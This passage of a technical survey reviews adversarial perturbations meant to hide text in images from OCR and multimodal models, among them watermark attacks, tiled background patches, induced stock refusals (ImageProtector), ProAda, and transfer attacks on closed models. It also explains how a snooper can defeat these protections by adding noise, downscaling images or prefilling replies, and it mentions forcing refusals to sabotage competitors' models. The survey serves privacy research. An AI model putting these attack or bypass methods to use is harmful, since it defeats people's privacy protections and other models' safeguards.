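| Tesseract | 10.7% | 100% | 94.4% | 0% |

EasyOCR misread nearly every word on the protected pages, yet ChatGPT still earned more than three quarters of the marks using its output. GOT-OCR2, a transformer-based reader, made far fewer word errors, but its output was less useful to ChatGPT. With protection, GOT-OCR2's word error rate fell slightly, while ChatGPT's score using its output dropped by a third of the total marks. In this test, the word error rate did not correctly rank the outputs by how much usable information they contained.

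The test was small, with one answer per output and a grade of 0, 1 or 2, so a single point changes a score by 5.6 percentage points. Misread words also matter less in an essay question than in an address, because ChatGPT can write a good answer from the general topic, while a snooper needs the exact house number.

### Measures for a privacy study

A privacy study should use the recovery rate as its main measure. This is the share of photographs for which a capable guesser names the true text after seeing the text-recognition model's output. The guesser should have a dictionary, a strong language model, whatever else the photograph shows, and examples of misreadings from the same perturbation method, since a determined snooper could generate them.

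Recovery depends partly on how many guesses a snooper can make. One who plans to send a letter may want a single address, while one who can check number plates against a register can try thousands. Reporting recovery within 1, 10 and 1,000 guesses would cover both. The study should also run the same guesser without the reader's output, because some text is predictable anyway. If the guesser recovers 40% of shop signs with the output and 35% without it, the output adds only five percentage points, so the perturbation has hidden nearly everything it could.

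A study should report results for words, names and numbers in separate rows, because a language model may restore nearly every common word but hardly any tracking numbers. For each group, it should give the character error rate, ignoring capitalization, and show how that rate varies between images. An average of 50% could mean that every word is half wrong, or that half the words are read perfectly and the rest are entirely wrong. The study should also count empty outputs separately.

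If the concern is bulk indexing, a study should measure how often a search for the true text finds the photograph, both with exact matching and with one or two errors allowed, and how many false matches each search returns. It should compare these figures with results for the unaltered photographs and for the same photographs with random noise of equal strength.

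## Watermarks, backgrounds and other reusable patterns

Computing a perturbation separately for each image has two practical faults, even if the result gives a snooper no clues to the text. The noise shows as grey speckle on plain white paper. The protector also has to repeat the computation for every image, which is slow for a large collection and unworkable for a web page that strangers can screenshot at any size.

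Some researchers address the first fault by disguising the perturbation as something people expect to see. Others address the second with a pattern that works behind any text.

### Hiding the perturbation in a watermark

People are used to watermarks on documents and tend to ignore them. *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks* (Chen and Xu, 2020) therefore allows changes only inside a watermark-shaped region. The attack lowers the CTC loss for a chosen wrong text without changing any pixel by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 (51 of 255 levels). At each step, it computes the gradient for the whole image and discards the part outside the watermark.

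This white-box attack was tested on a Chinese CTC reader with 158 lines of newspaper text. The goal was to replace one character in each line with a similar-looking one of opposite meaning.

| Where the attack could change pixels | Chosen text output | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 92.4% | 0.0102 |
| Inside the watermark | 60.8% | 0.0020 |
| Inside the watermark, darkening only | 52.5% | 0.0023 |
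| Inside a grey watermark already added to the image | 55.1% | 0.0094 |
| Around the edges of the characters | 87.3% | 0.0058 |

The watermark kept the page cleaner but reduced the number of successes by about a third. Chen and Xu attribute part of the reduction to placing every watermark in the centre of the image, regardless of where the target character was. The version that follows the edges of the characters avoids this problem, and its changes look like a printing flaw.

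The same images changed Tesseract's output on 84% to 100% of the lines, although Tesseract produced the chosen text on fewer than 20%. A plain grey watermark changed its output on only 17%, so the computed pattern was more disruptive than an ordinary mark. But a line counts as changed even if only one character is wrong. In one example, the reader output the driving licence number NHL12506717 as NAL12505717, getting nine of the eleven characters right.

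*FAWA* (Chen, Sun and Xu, 2020) chooses the watermark's position automatically. It first runs an ordinary attack on the whole image, then finds the largest area that the attack changes and places the watermark there. Chen, Sun and Xu tested it on Calamari, an open-source CTC program, with English text in five fonts. Calamari output the chosen text for every image, even when the target was a random dictionary word of the same length as the original.

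With a watermark, the reported perturbations are about 60% smaller and take 78% fewer steps. The size comparison evidently leaves out the watermark itself, which hides the perturbations but is visible to anyone. For single words, the reported mean squared error is between 13 and 45 on the 0–255 scale. The watermark's grey differs from white by 81 levels, so covering just 1% of the image with it would add about 66.

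The plain watermark alone, before any perturbation was computed, reduced the share of words that Calamari read correctly from 100% to 77% in Georgia and to 7% in Courier, a thin typeface. This makes it an easy starting point for someone who wants the text misread but doesn't need a particular error.

The watermark has to lie across the protected words. When Chen, Sun and Xu shifted it about 10 pixels away from the target letter, success fell to between 36% and 45% in four of the fonts, and the attack needed much stronger changes. People must therefore read the text through the mark. Colour makes this easier, because many OCR programs first convert an image to grey with the formula

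grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

With red at 255 and blue at 0, a green value of 166 gives the watermark's grey of 174. The program receives the same grey image as before, while a person sees black letters on orange. A program that uses colour directly would receive a different image, so the perturbation might not work on it.

### Decorative lettering and accents

A designer who controls the lettering can hide the perturbation in its texture. Liu, Cao and Zhang (2022), in *Generative Adversarial Examples for Sequential Text Recognition Models with Artistic Text Style*, start with software that renders plain letters in the style of a sample picture. They retrain the part that paints the texture so that the lettering still resembles normally styled text but a text reader outputs chosen characters instead. They suggest using the method for posters and signs that carry names,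 addresses or phone numbers.

On six-digit numbers, the attack succeeded on every image against all five scene text readers that Xu and colleagues had also attacked. On six-letter words, its success rate reached 100% but fell as the lettering was required to look more like the normal version. In a study, 40 people saw each perturbed image for two seconds beside its normally styled counterpart and chose the more realistic one. They picked the perturbed image 49.6% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The study did not measure how easily people could read either version.

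In Xu and colleagues' tests, the lettering also transferred between readers better than the faint noise did, with an average success rate of about 46% compared with about 15%. Lettering made for CRNN misled the other readers on 71% to 88% of images, depending on how strongly the style deformed the letters, but lettering made for RARE misled the others on only 9% to 33%. All five readers were trained on the same collection of artistic text, which probably inflated these rates.

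A more serious weakness for privacy protection is that the method always replaces a given character with the same wrong one. In the digit test, 1 always became 5, 4 became 2 and 6 became 1, so 146535 came out as 521393. This is a simple substitution cipher, so a snooper who obtained a few known examples could decode every other number that used the same lettering. Letter frequencies might be enough to decode longer texts. A designer could avoid this by training several versions with different substitutions.

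The protector can't redesign the letters in an existing photograph, but can smooth the noise instead. Up-sampling, which enlarges an image by adding pixels between the existing ones, gives the perturbation more pixels to spread over. The protector can also vary the perturbation's strength across the image using a measure of visual quality. Both are ways to avoid the isolated specks of few-pixel attacks, which a filter can remove.

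The accents in *When Vision Fails* are another way to disguise text that starts out on a computer. They are combining marks from Unicode, the standard for encoding characters, and can attach to any letter. With up to five of them in a short English sentence, TrOCR's output differed from the original by an average of about 12 edits. But when 194 participants retyped marked sentences, leaving out the marks, between 93% and 98% got each sentence right. Anyone with the encoded text can undo the protection by deleting the marks, but someone with only a picture of the text cannot do this directly.

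### One tile behind any text

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Defensive Underpainting Patch*, change only the background behind the text. They compute one small square pattern, usually 30 × 30 pixels, and tile it across that background. A website owner can use the same pattern on every page, and a screenshot of any part of a page will contain many copies of it.

The tile targets a kind of text detector that gives every pixel a probability of belonging to text, then groups the likely pixels into regions for the recogniser. Training starts with a blank white tile and repeats the following steps 100 times.

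1. Take a batch of screenshots and resize them at random, so that the tile meets characters of many sizes.
2. Repeat the tile behind the text without changing the character pixels.
3. Resize the result at random, to imitate a snooper who zooms in or out.
4. Run the detector and compute the loss.
5. Adjust the tile to lower the loss, keeping every pixel within 30 levels of white.

The loss has two parts:

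loss = mean of P² + λ × D

P is the detector's estimated probability that each pixel contains text, so the first part falls as the text disappears from the detector's output. D is the mean squared difference between the detector's internal features for the protected page and for the tiled background with no text on it. Lowering D makes these features more alike, so the tile depends less on the final layers of one particular detector.

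Earlier attacks instead pushed internal features away from those of the clean image. Deng and colleagues argue that this would backfire here because the same tile lies behind both words and blank areas. Changing the features may hide the words but may also make the detector mark blank areas as text. They add D only once the tile has reached a certain average darkness, because adding it earlier would pull the tile back towards plain white.

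They trained the tile on 516 screenshots of English web pages and documents, using a text detector called CRAFT, and tested it on 80 others. With an average darkening of 9%, or about 23 of 255 levels, CRAFT's recall (the share of the text it found) fell to 3.9% of its usual value. At 12%, it fell to 0.1%, but they found the background unpleasant to look at. The tile also worked on coloured text and, in examples, on Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. It protected very small characters less well.

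The pattern consists mainly of broad, gradual changes, which may explain why it withstands compression and resizing. At 9% darkening, CRAFT's recall rose to 8.5% of its usual value after JPEG compression at the highest quality and to 20.9% at quality 50. Shrinking the page to 60% of its size raised recall to about 29%. The team had trained the tile on CRAFT, so these tests do not show how well it would work against an unknown detector after compression.

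A snooper could do more damage with a simpler operation, turning every pixel lighter than mid-grey to white. No background pixel is more than 30 levels darker than white, so this would erase the whole pattern and leave black text intact. The tile is vulnerable because of its low contrast with the paper, which also makes it pleasant to read over.

*Universal Adversarial Watermarking for Text Image Protection via Template-based Underpainting* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to two tiles, one for 0 and one for 1. The arrangement of the tiles encodes a 64-bit message, such as the identity of a document's recipient. If the recipient leaks a screenshot, the owner can recover the message even if OCR has read the text. Training takes about six minutes on a graphics card, after which an ordinary processor can protect a page in 0.15 seconds.

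### Missed text and false detections

Yan and colleagues also retested the single tile on 100 synthetic pages. The table shows how much of each detector's usual recall remained with a 9% darkening. The last column shows the same for precision, the share of the marked area that contains text. EasyOCR is a complete OCR program, but this test used only its detector.

| Detector | Recall left, Deng and colleagues | Recall left, retest by Yan and colleagues | Recall left, two tiles | Precision left, two tiles |
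|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 3% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 27% |
| DBNet | 83% | 78% | 77% | 28% |
| EasyOCR | 37% | 75% | 68% | 73% |
| PAN++ | 38% | 44% | 57% | 88% |
| PSENet | 55% | 62% | 60% | 86% |

The tiles hide nearly everything from CRAFT, but the other detectors still find about half to four fifths of what they found before. Deng and colleagues also report 8% for PAN++ in a second table, but the retest supports the higher figure. EasyOCR's results show why a single test isn't enough. Its detector is based on CRAFT, yet the tile trained on CRAFT left it with 37% of its recall on one set of pages and 75% on another.

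DBNet, by contrast, still finds most of the text, but it also marks large blank areas as text, so its precision drops sharply. Deng and colleagues count this as protection because the output fills with irrelevant characters. That may frustrate someone who wants a clean copy of a novel, but it does little to hide an address, since a search for MILL LANE can still find those words in the output.

Combining precision and recall into one score can conceal this difference. Yan and colleagues use the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), for several of their comparisons. With their two tiles, DBNet keeps 41% of its usual F1 score and PAN++ keeps 69%, which makes the text look safer from DBNet. But recall is more useful for judging privacy, and DBNet still finds 77% of the text it found before, compared with 57% for PAN++.

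The evidence from commercial services is limited to examples, with no error rates. Aliyun and Baidu located most of the characters on Deng and colleagues' protected pages but misread many of them, and Baidu also read blank areas as text. Yan and colleagues show detection errors by ChatGPT-4o and by the text readers in WeChat and QQ, two Chinese messaging apps.

### Attacking the detector or the recogniser

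An effective attack on the detector leaves less to recover than most attacks on the recogniser. If the detector misses the whole address, the software outputs nothing, so a snooper has no misreading like MILL LAME to correct. One pattern can also hide many different words, because a detector responds to features that most text shares, such as dense, high-contrast strokes. A recogniser has to tell letters apart, and a perturbation that changes one letter often depends on the letters around it. Chen, Sun and Xu's watermark fully controlled the output of Calamari, a recogniser, but had little effect on detectors. In Yan and colleagues' retest, CRAFT, DBNet, PAN++ and PSENet all kept more than 90% of their recall.

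When a pattern fails to fool the detector, whole words tend to be exposed. If the detector marks the surname and misses the address, the recogniser may read the surname perfectly. A snooper can also bypass the detector by drawing a box around the label by hand, or by cutting the picture into overlapping strips and sending each one to the recogniser. Drawing boxes by hand is impractical for millions of pictures, but using strips only requires more computation. A pattern that disturbs both the detector and the recogniser would be safer, and the misspellings by Aliyun and Baidu suggest that a background trained only on a detector can also disturb the recogniser somewhat.

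### Two backgrounds on one screen

*ProTegO* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes the background less visible by alternating two complementary versions of it on the screen, fast enough for the eye to blend them. If a background pixel should appear as a grey of 200, one frame might show it at 180 and the next at 220. The eye sees roughly 200, but a screenshot captures only one frame, with the disturbance at full strength.

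He and colleagues train the backgrounds to mislead recognisers, and their published code also uses a detector, DBNet++, to guide the training. The same backgrounds work behind any text. They report high protection rates across recognisers of different designs. They also tested commercial readers from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei, Baidu, Apple and Xiaomi. For the readers built into phones and apps, they alternated the frames at the monitor's refresh rate, took screenshots by hand at random moments and submitted them.

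The protection depends on the snooper capturing a single frame. Someone who takes several screenshots and averages two different frames recovers nearly the plain background that people see. A camera can do the same without any processing, because on a screen that refreshes 60 times a second, an exposure of a thirtieth of a second covers both frames.

### From documents to photographs

A published photograph is a single still image, so it cannot alternate between two backgrounds. A tile is easier to adapt, but it requires control over the background. The owner of a web page knows which pixels are text and can repaint the rest, but a photographer has to separate the letters from the paper, then fit the pattern to the label's angle and shadows. This might work for a flat white parcel label in good light. It would be much harder with raised characters on a licence plate or paint on rough brick.

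Yan and colleagues tested more difficult backgrounds, though still on computer-generated pages. CRAFT's recall fell to 5% on plain light grey, but only to 15% on a dense mixture of textures. They explain that the textures' own edges and patterns dilute the perturbation's effect. A street scene contains far more edges and patterns than a page. Scale is another obstacle, because characters on the test pages were 15 to 45 pixels high and an address on a distant parcel may be smaller.

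A perturbation spread over the whole photograph would not require the protector to control the background. Deng and colleagues cite an earlier universal perturbation that does this against scene text detectors, but note that it works only for images of a fixed size. A visible watermark also suits an ordinary photograph, and many photographers already add one. But the protector would have to place it across the address and compute it separately for each picture, which would require access to a suitable text-reading model.

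The person who prints the text is better placed to add the pattern than the photographer, because it will then appear in photographs taken by anyone. A courier could print it on every label, or a conference organiser on every badge. Yan and colleagues tested this with pages on A4 paper and on a monitor, using a stronger darkening of 12%, and photographed them with a phone. From straight ahead, the detector kept less than 40% of its usual F1 score at distances between about 40 and 60 centimetres. The effect weakened at 30 centimetres, where the camera lost focus, and from 70 centimetres, where the pattern became too small to resolve. Most photographs of a parcel on a doorstep would be taken from more than 70 centimetres away.

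## Perturbations against multimodal language models

The tiled backgrounds hide text from a detector, but most multimodal language models have no separate text detector because they process the whole photograph as visual tokens. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) locates the layers at which text in an image begins to affect the output and finds that they depend on how a model combines vision with language. To hide the address on a parcel label, a perturbation has to disturb the visual tokens or change how the language model processes them.

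Some document readers still have a separate layout step, and a snooper can get around a perturbation that relies on disrupting it. In *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, Han, Dang and colleagues (2026) attacked MinerU2.5, which divides a page into regions and then reads each one. The perturbation raised the normalised edit distance to 0.85, where 0 is a perfect transcription. When they supplied the regions from the unaltered pages, the distance fell to 0.07, although the model was still reading perturbed pixels.

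Like some specialised text readers, a multimodal language model can restore familiar words from damaged letters. It may also combine a half-legible label with a road sign elsewhere in the picture.

The protector also can't foresee which question a snooper will ask. Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfeit Answers*, perturbed 1,000 invoices, each with five questions, to mislead two small document models, Pix2Struct and Donut. The models answered the chosen questions wrongly, but their answers to other questions about the same invoice hardly changed. Averaging the attack over several questions didn't make it work on questions it hadn't been optimized for. A perturbation that hides the surname on a parcel label may therefore leave the tracking number readable.

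### Spoiling the answer or forcing a refusal

A protector can try to make the model answer incorrectly or decline to answer. Sun and colleagues sought incorrect output when they attacked DeepSeek-OCR using only its transcriptions. *ArmorOCR* (2026) illustrates that visibly distorted lettering can also cause misreadings.

Han and colleagues developed a white-box method that spoils a model's answers about an image even when the attacker doesn't know the question. It reduces the similarity between each visual token of the altered image and the corresponding token of the original. It changes only the strokes of a visible watermark that repeats the word "confidential", but it can change them by up to half the full pixel range.

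They tested it on 1,592 questions from TextVQA, a collection of questions about text in everyday photographs. Qwen2.5-VL scored 79% on the unaltered photographs, 76% with an ordinary watermark and 31% with the adversarial one. InternVL2.5 scored 77%, 71% and 22%. In a separate test on document pages, 15 volunteers judged the original text fully readable in about 98% of their ratings, compared with 99% for clean pages.

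The watermark's effectiveness depended on the model and the image size. On documents, a watermark computed for Qwen2.5-VL made 12% of InternVL2.5's previously correct answers wrong, only slightly more than the 9% for an ordinary watermark. Even against Qwen2.5-VL, the success rate dropped from 98% to 17% when the longer side of the page was limited to 1,280 pixels. Han and colleagues count an attack as successful even if the answer has only one wrong digit.

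A refusal has one advantage over a misreading, which is that it gives a snooper no letters to correct. But it also shows that something is odd about the picture, and the model's visual tokens may still encode the text, so the snooper has a reason to try again.

### How ImageProtector induces a refusal

*Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents ImageProtector, a white-box method that makes a model reply with a stock refusal such as "Sorry, I can't assist with that request." It is meant to stop people from running open-weight models (those with downloadable weights) over large numbers of personal photographs.

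The protector first needs *shadow questions*, which stand in for whatever the snooper will ask. If the protector knows the exact question, one shadow question is enough. If the protector knows only the subject, a language model writes ten rephrasings of an example. If the protector knows neither, the model writes fifty general questions that someone might ask about any picture. The published examples include "What is the text in this image?"

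ImageProtector then works as follows.

1. Pick one of ten stock refusals at random and start with no perturbation.
2. Draw a small batch of shadow questions and compute how unlikely the refusal is as a reply to each.
3. Compute the gradient of this loss for every pixel value.
4. Move every pixel value by the same small amount, up or down, in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Cut back any change larger than 8 of 255 levels.
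6. Return to step 2 until the loss stays very low or the steps run out.

The loss resembles the one for attention decoders, with the question added and the refusal as the target:

refusal loss = −[log p(r₁ | x′, q) + log p(r₂ | x′, q, r₁) + … + log p(rₙ | x′, q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)]

Here x′ is the altered photograph, q is a shadow question and r₁ to rₙ are the tokens of the refusal. ImageProtector averages this loss over the questions, and also over the models if the protector wants to cover several. If a refusal has three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.90 and 0.95, the loss is about 4.8, and the first token accounts for 4.6 of it. Once the model has begun with "Sorry", the rest of the refusal is likely, so the perturbation mostly has to change how the reply begins.

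Using many questions makes refusals much more common. ImageProtector with general questions caused refusals on 88% of images, compared with only 2% for an earlier attack that Shao and colleagues adapted without any shadow questions. Both figures are for LLaVA-1.5 on VQAv2, a set of questions mostly about objects and scenes. Refusals peaked at a pixel limit of 8 and became rarer above it, which Shao and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the shadow questions.

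Computing the perturbation took 45.6 minutes of GPU time per image on LLaVA-1.5 with ten or fifty shadow questions. Someone protecting one parcel photograph could tolerate that, but a platform would need about 760,000 GPU hours to protect a million pictures.

### Results on questions about text

Shao and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 100 image-question pairs from each of four datasets. Only TextVQA requires reading. CelebA contains questions about people's faces, and the other two contain questions about everyday scenes. The researchers asked each question three times, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply was a refusal.

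| Refusals on TextVQA | Exact question known | Ten rephrasings | Fifty general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 91% | 81% | 86% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 81% | 88% | 86% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 88% | 86% | 75% |
| InstructBLIP | 92% | 90% | 83% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 98% | 85% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97% | 85% | 74% |
| Average on TextVQA | 91% | 86% | 80% |
| Average on the other three datasets | 96% | 93% | 88% |

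The last column is the most realistic for a published photograph. On average, the models still gave some other reply to one in five questions about text. TextVQA had the lowest average of the four datasets in every column. With 100 questions per model, each individual rate could be off by about 8 percentage points.

The models may not have been able to read much of this text even without the perturbations. Shao and colleagues shrank the pictures to 224 × 224 pixels for all the models except Phi-4-multimodal and Qwen2.5-VL. In a photograph 1,000 pixels wide, letters 40 pixels high would shrink to about 9. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model than any of the six, recognised 49% of text at a character height of 9 pixels and 86% at 15.

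The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) shows the same effect on TextVQA. A small version of Gemma scored 44% when its encoder received images 256 pixels wide and 58% when they were 896 pixels wide. *Efficient Architectures for High Resolution Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that higher resolution helps most when the answer occupies a small part of the picture, as an address on a parcel usually does.

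The four models at 224 pixels may therefore have answered only about half of the TextVQA questions correctly before any perturbation, or fewer, so many of the refusals on TextVQA may have replaced wrong answers. Shao and colleagues report accuracy on unaltered images only for LLaVA-1.5 on VQAv2, where it was 92%. The judge also counted any reply with words like "sorry" or "unfortunately" as a refusal, which could have included apologies for being unable to read tiny letters. LLaVA-1.5 never refused on unaltered VQAv2 images, but there is no such baseline for TextVQA.

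A person would also struggle to read a parcel label at 224 × 224 pixels. Someone who wants friends to read it has to publish a larger picture, and a snooper can crop out the label and submit it alone at a higher resolution. The tests don't cover this case. The results for Qwen2.5-VL are more informative because it received larger images and Han and colleagues found that it reads TextVQA photographs well. It refused 74% of the text questions when the protector had only general shadow questions, the lowest rate of the six.

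### Other models and countermeasures

One perturbation can work against several models if the protector includes them all in the loss. When Shao and colleagues did this with LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL-Chat, the models refused 90%, 80% and 80% of questions, respectively, although the test used only ten image-question pairs.

An earlier version of the method, described by Shao, Liu and colleagues in *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024), caused almost no refusals on models that were not included in the optimisation. The paper presents this as a benefit for a hypothetical company that sabotages its competitors' models and wants its own to keep working. For someone protecting a photograph, it is a weakness, because a snooper only has to switch to a model the protector left out.

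Shao and colleagues also tested three countermeasures on LLaVA-1.5 with VQAv2. The simplest adds random noise to the picture. DiffPure adds noise and then uses an image-generating model to reconstruct a clean version. In adversarial training, the snooper collects protected pictures and trains LLaVA-1.5 further on them.

| Countermeasure | Refusals on protected images | Accuracy on unprotected images |
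|---|---|---|
| None | Over 90% | 92% |
| Noise of about 5 levels | Almost none | About 80% |
| DiffPure, one step | Under 20% | 82% |
| DiffPure, two steps | Almost none | 78% |
| Adversarial training, three rounds | About 60% | Significantly lower |

Shao and colleagues conclude that noise is an insufficient countermeasure because it lowers the model's accuracy. That loss would matter a great deal if the snooper had to add noise to every picture. But stock refusals are easy to detect automatically, so a program could add noise only to the pictures the model refuses and ask again. The model would keep its full accuracy on all the other pictures, and each protected photograph would require one more query.

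It is unclear whether the second answer would be right, because the accuracy figures come from unprotected images and the noise that removes the refusal may leave other errors behind. The noise may also damage small lettering more than the large objects in most VQAv2 pictures.

A snooper may not need to change the picture. When Shao and colleagues repeated the same question within one conversation, LLaVA-1.5's refusal rate fell from 88% to about 70% for perturbations based on general shadow questions. Someone running an open-weight model can also write the first words of its reply, such as "The label reads", and let the model continue. The refusal loss scores each token given the earlier tokens of the refusal, so it does not directly train the perturbation to block a reply that starts differently. Shao and colleagues did not test replies started this way.

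### Refusing only the private questions

ImageProtector also blocks questions that aren't private. Models refused 84% of general-knowledge questions unrelated to the picture, such as "What is a likely consequence of ignorance of rules?", even when the protector had used general shadow questions. A blind person who relies on a model to describe photographs would get no description of the parcel or the doorstep.

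*Answer It or Not?* (Bai, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes ProAda, a perturbation meant to stop a model from answering private questions about a picture without affecting its answers to other questions. It uses two losses. One pushes the replies to private questions towards a fixed word, normally "Unknown", and the other keeps the replies to general questions close to what the model said about the unaltered picture. The private loss applies at every step and the general one at every ninth.

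As it runs, ProAda also makes the private questions harder to block. Every five steps, it shifts a private question's numerical representation in the direction that makes the answer "Unknown" less likely, so that the perturbation has to work on more than a few fixed wordings. A small classifier checks whether the shifted question still counts as private, and ProAda discards the shift if it doesn't.

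Bai and colleagues tested ProAda against the model BLIP-2 on 200 photographs, with a pixel limit of 16. They wrote ten questions for each of 24 kinds of private content and took 190 general questions from earlier work. They used a fifth of the private questions and a twentieth of the general ones for optimisation, and all of them for evaluation.

With ProAda, BLIP-2 replied "Unknown" to 93.0% of the private questions and kept its original answer, or a very similar one, for 92.4% of the general ones. CroPA, an earlier attack, was computed only on private questions. It blocked 91.3% of those but preserved only 55.3% of the general answers. On LLaVA-1.5, ProAda blocked 98.3% of the private questions and preserved 77.6% of the general answers.

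The private list for the parcel photograph contains "What is the home address in this image?", and there are similar questions about names, phone numbers, handwriting and licence plates. The general list includes "Is there text in the image?" and "Can you see a mailbox in the image?" If ProAda worked as intended, a model could confirm that there is a label and describe the doorstep without giving the address. The results don't show whether it does this for text, because Bai and colleagues combine the address questions with ones about faces, disabilities and fingerprints. They also count a private question as blocked without checking whether BLIP-2 could read the text before the perturbation was added.

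The two kinds of question are also hard to tell apart when they concern text. "Transcribe everything you can see" doesn't mention anything private, but the answer would include the address. A snooper might also ask "Is the house number 14?", which has the same form as many harmless yes-or-no questions that ProAda is meant to leave unaffected. Bai and colleagues didn't test either prompt.

A protector who knows where the text is could avoid the problem by hiding that area whatever the question. *VIP* (2025) does this with a perturbation that steers the vision encoder's attention away from a chosen region while keeping the rest of the picture usable. This seems better suited to a parcel label than sorting questions, since the protector can see the label but can't predict how questions will be worded. *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy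 Protection* (2026) instead lets legitimate users remove the perturbation.

Like most other methods, ProAda is weak against unknown models. Perturbations computed on BLIP-2 changed the replies to 54% of private questions on InstructBLIP, 37% on MiniGPT-4 and 10% on LLaVA-1.5. These percentages include any change in the reply, even a harmless rewording. InstructBLIP replied "Unknown" to only 10% of the questions.

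ProAda held up better than ImageProtector against simple changes to the picture. It still blocked between 80% and 82% of the private questions after noise, blurring, a brightness change or a reduction in colour depth, and 62% after rotation. But ProAda's pixel limit is twice ImageProtector's, and the noise used to test it may have been weaker, so these results don't show that it is the sturdier method.

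### Tests on current closed models

No published test appears to measure whether a perturbation stops Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or any Gemini 4 model from reading text in a photograph. Shao and colleagues excluded closed models because their method requires access to the model's weights, and Bai and colleagues tested only older open models.

The closest evidence concerns objects rather than text. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) perturbed photographs so that several open vision encoders would represent them like a different, chosen picture. They then asked closed models for short captions of the perturbed photograph and the chosen picture, and counted the attack as a success if another model rated the captions' similarity at 0.5 or more out of 1. Their best attack succeeded on 37% of pictures with GPT-6.1 Sol, 72% with Claude Opus 5.5 and 51% with Gemini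 4 Argon.

These rates required a pixel limit of 16. In a test on open models with fewer encoders, halving the limit to 8 cut the success rate from 69% to 25%. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 67%, also for picture content, across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

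The measured success rate also depends heavily on the similarity threshold. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports results for a threshold of 0.9, where its attack succeeded on 3% to 15% of pictures, depending on the closed model. With a looser threshold, the caption from a successful attack may still describe much of the original scene.

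These results show that faint changes can transfer to recent closed models, which makes a similar attack on text worth trying. A protector could, for instance, choose a target picture of the same parcel with a blank label. But a wrong caption is weak evidence that the address is safe. An ordinary caption, such as "a cardboard box on a doorstep", wouldn't include the address either, and the model might still read the address correctly when someone asks for it.

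## Distortions that people can read and machines cannot

Most of the perturbations described so far are computed on a particular model and often fail on others. A protector can instead distort the text visibly, with overlaps, blur or stripes that hinder machines more than people. This requires no access to a model, because it exploits a general difference in how people and machines read. People can piece a letter together from fragments, ignore a pattern that lies across it, or squint to blur out distracting detail. Models trained mainly on ordinary text are often bad at all three.

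The picture will look altered, so limits such as L-infinity are of little use here. The important measure is how well people can still read the text.

### Cut, fused and overlaid characters

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, tested two distortions on computer-rendered text. For Chinese, they cut the characters of 100 four-character idioms horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and joined parts of different characters into new shapes. For English, they took 100 eight-letter words, coloured the first four letters red and the last four green, and laid one half over the other, such as "hard" over "ware" for "hardware".

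Ten people, all native readers of the script they were shown, got every item right, while nine models from 2024 and 2025 got almost none. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on the idioms, with 5.2%, when the prompt explained that each shape combined two characters. GPT-5 did best on the English words, with 20%, also after an explanation. The models never read "hardware" or "checksum" correctly but got "keyboard" right in 56% of attempts.

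The perfect human score may not hold for private text. Chinese speakers know the idioms as fixed phrases, so they may recall a whole idiom from a few recognisable strokes, and the English items were all dictionary words. Readers would have no such help with an unfamiliar surname or a tracking number.

A simple program could also separate the English halves by colour. On a white background, the red channel of the image shows only the green letters, and the green channel shows only the red ones.

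### Two texts in the same place

Decoy Font, which the type company Mixfont released in July 2026, puts two messages in one line of lettering. As Dezeen's *Decoy Font protects messages from being read by AI* (2026) explains, each position holds a thin, crisp outline of one letter over a dark, blurry shape of another. Chatbots read the outlines, while people can read both but usually notice the blurry letters more, especially when they squint or step back. In one of Mixfont's examples, people see SLEEP EARLY, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 reported BINGE SHOWS.

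The downloadable version of the font produces gibberish instead of a believable decoy, and this made some chatbots suspicious.

İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, used the method to render 300 images, each with two English phrases of equal length. They tested six closed models: GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. One prompt asked for all the text. The other explained the two layers and told the model to ignore the outlines and read the shading as if the image were blurred. Ten people read the same images, with two assigned to each fifth of the set. The table shows how often each group got the whole phrase exactly right.

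| Layer and image size | People | Models, plain prompt | Models, explanatory prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlined decoy, 512 × 512 pixels | 99.7% | 80–99% | 94–99.7% |
| Shaded message, 512 × 512 pixels | 96.3% | 0% | 0–1% |
| Outlined decoy, 64 × 64 pixels | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shaded message, 64 × 64 pixels | 98.7% | 94–100% | 95–100% |

At full size, the explanation barely helped. Several models returned a second phrase, but it was usually unrelated to the hidden one. Occasionally a model got a few letters right and guessed the others. The models recovered very little of the hidden text. The highest average similarity to it was 0.32, where 1 means identical, and two unrelated phrases with matching word lengths would score roughly 0.2 because their spaces line up and a few letters agree by chance.

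Shrinking the image removes the protection. The thin outlines disappear, the broad shading survives, and every model reads the hidden message about as well as people do. Anyone who suspects a second layer needs only one extra query with a smaller copy. The technique predates the font. *SemVink* (2025) reports that models recognised 0% to 5% of the text and objects hidden in full-size images, and 91% to 100% after the images were shrunk to 32 to 128 pixels.

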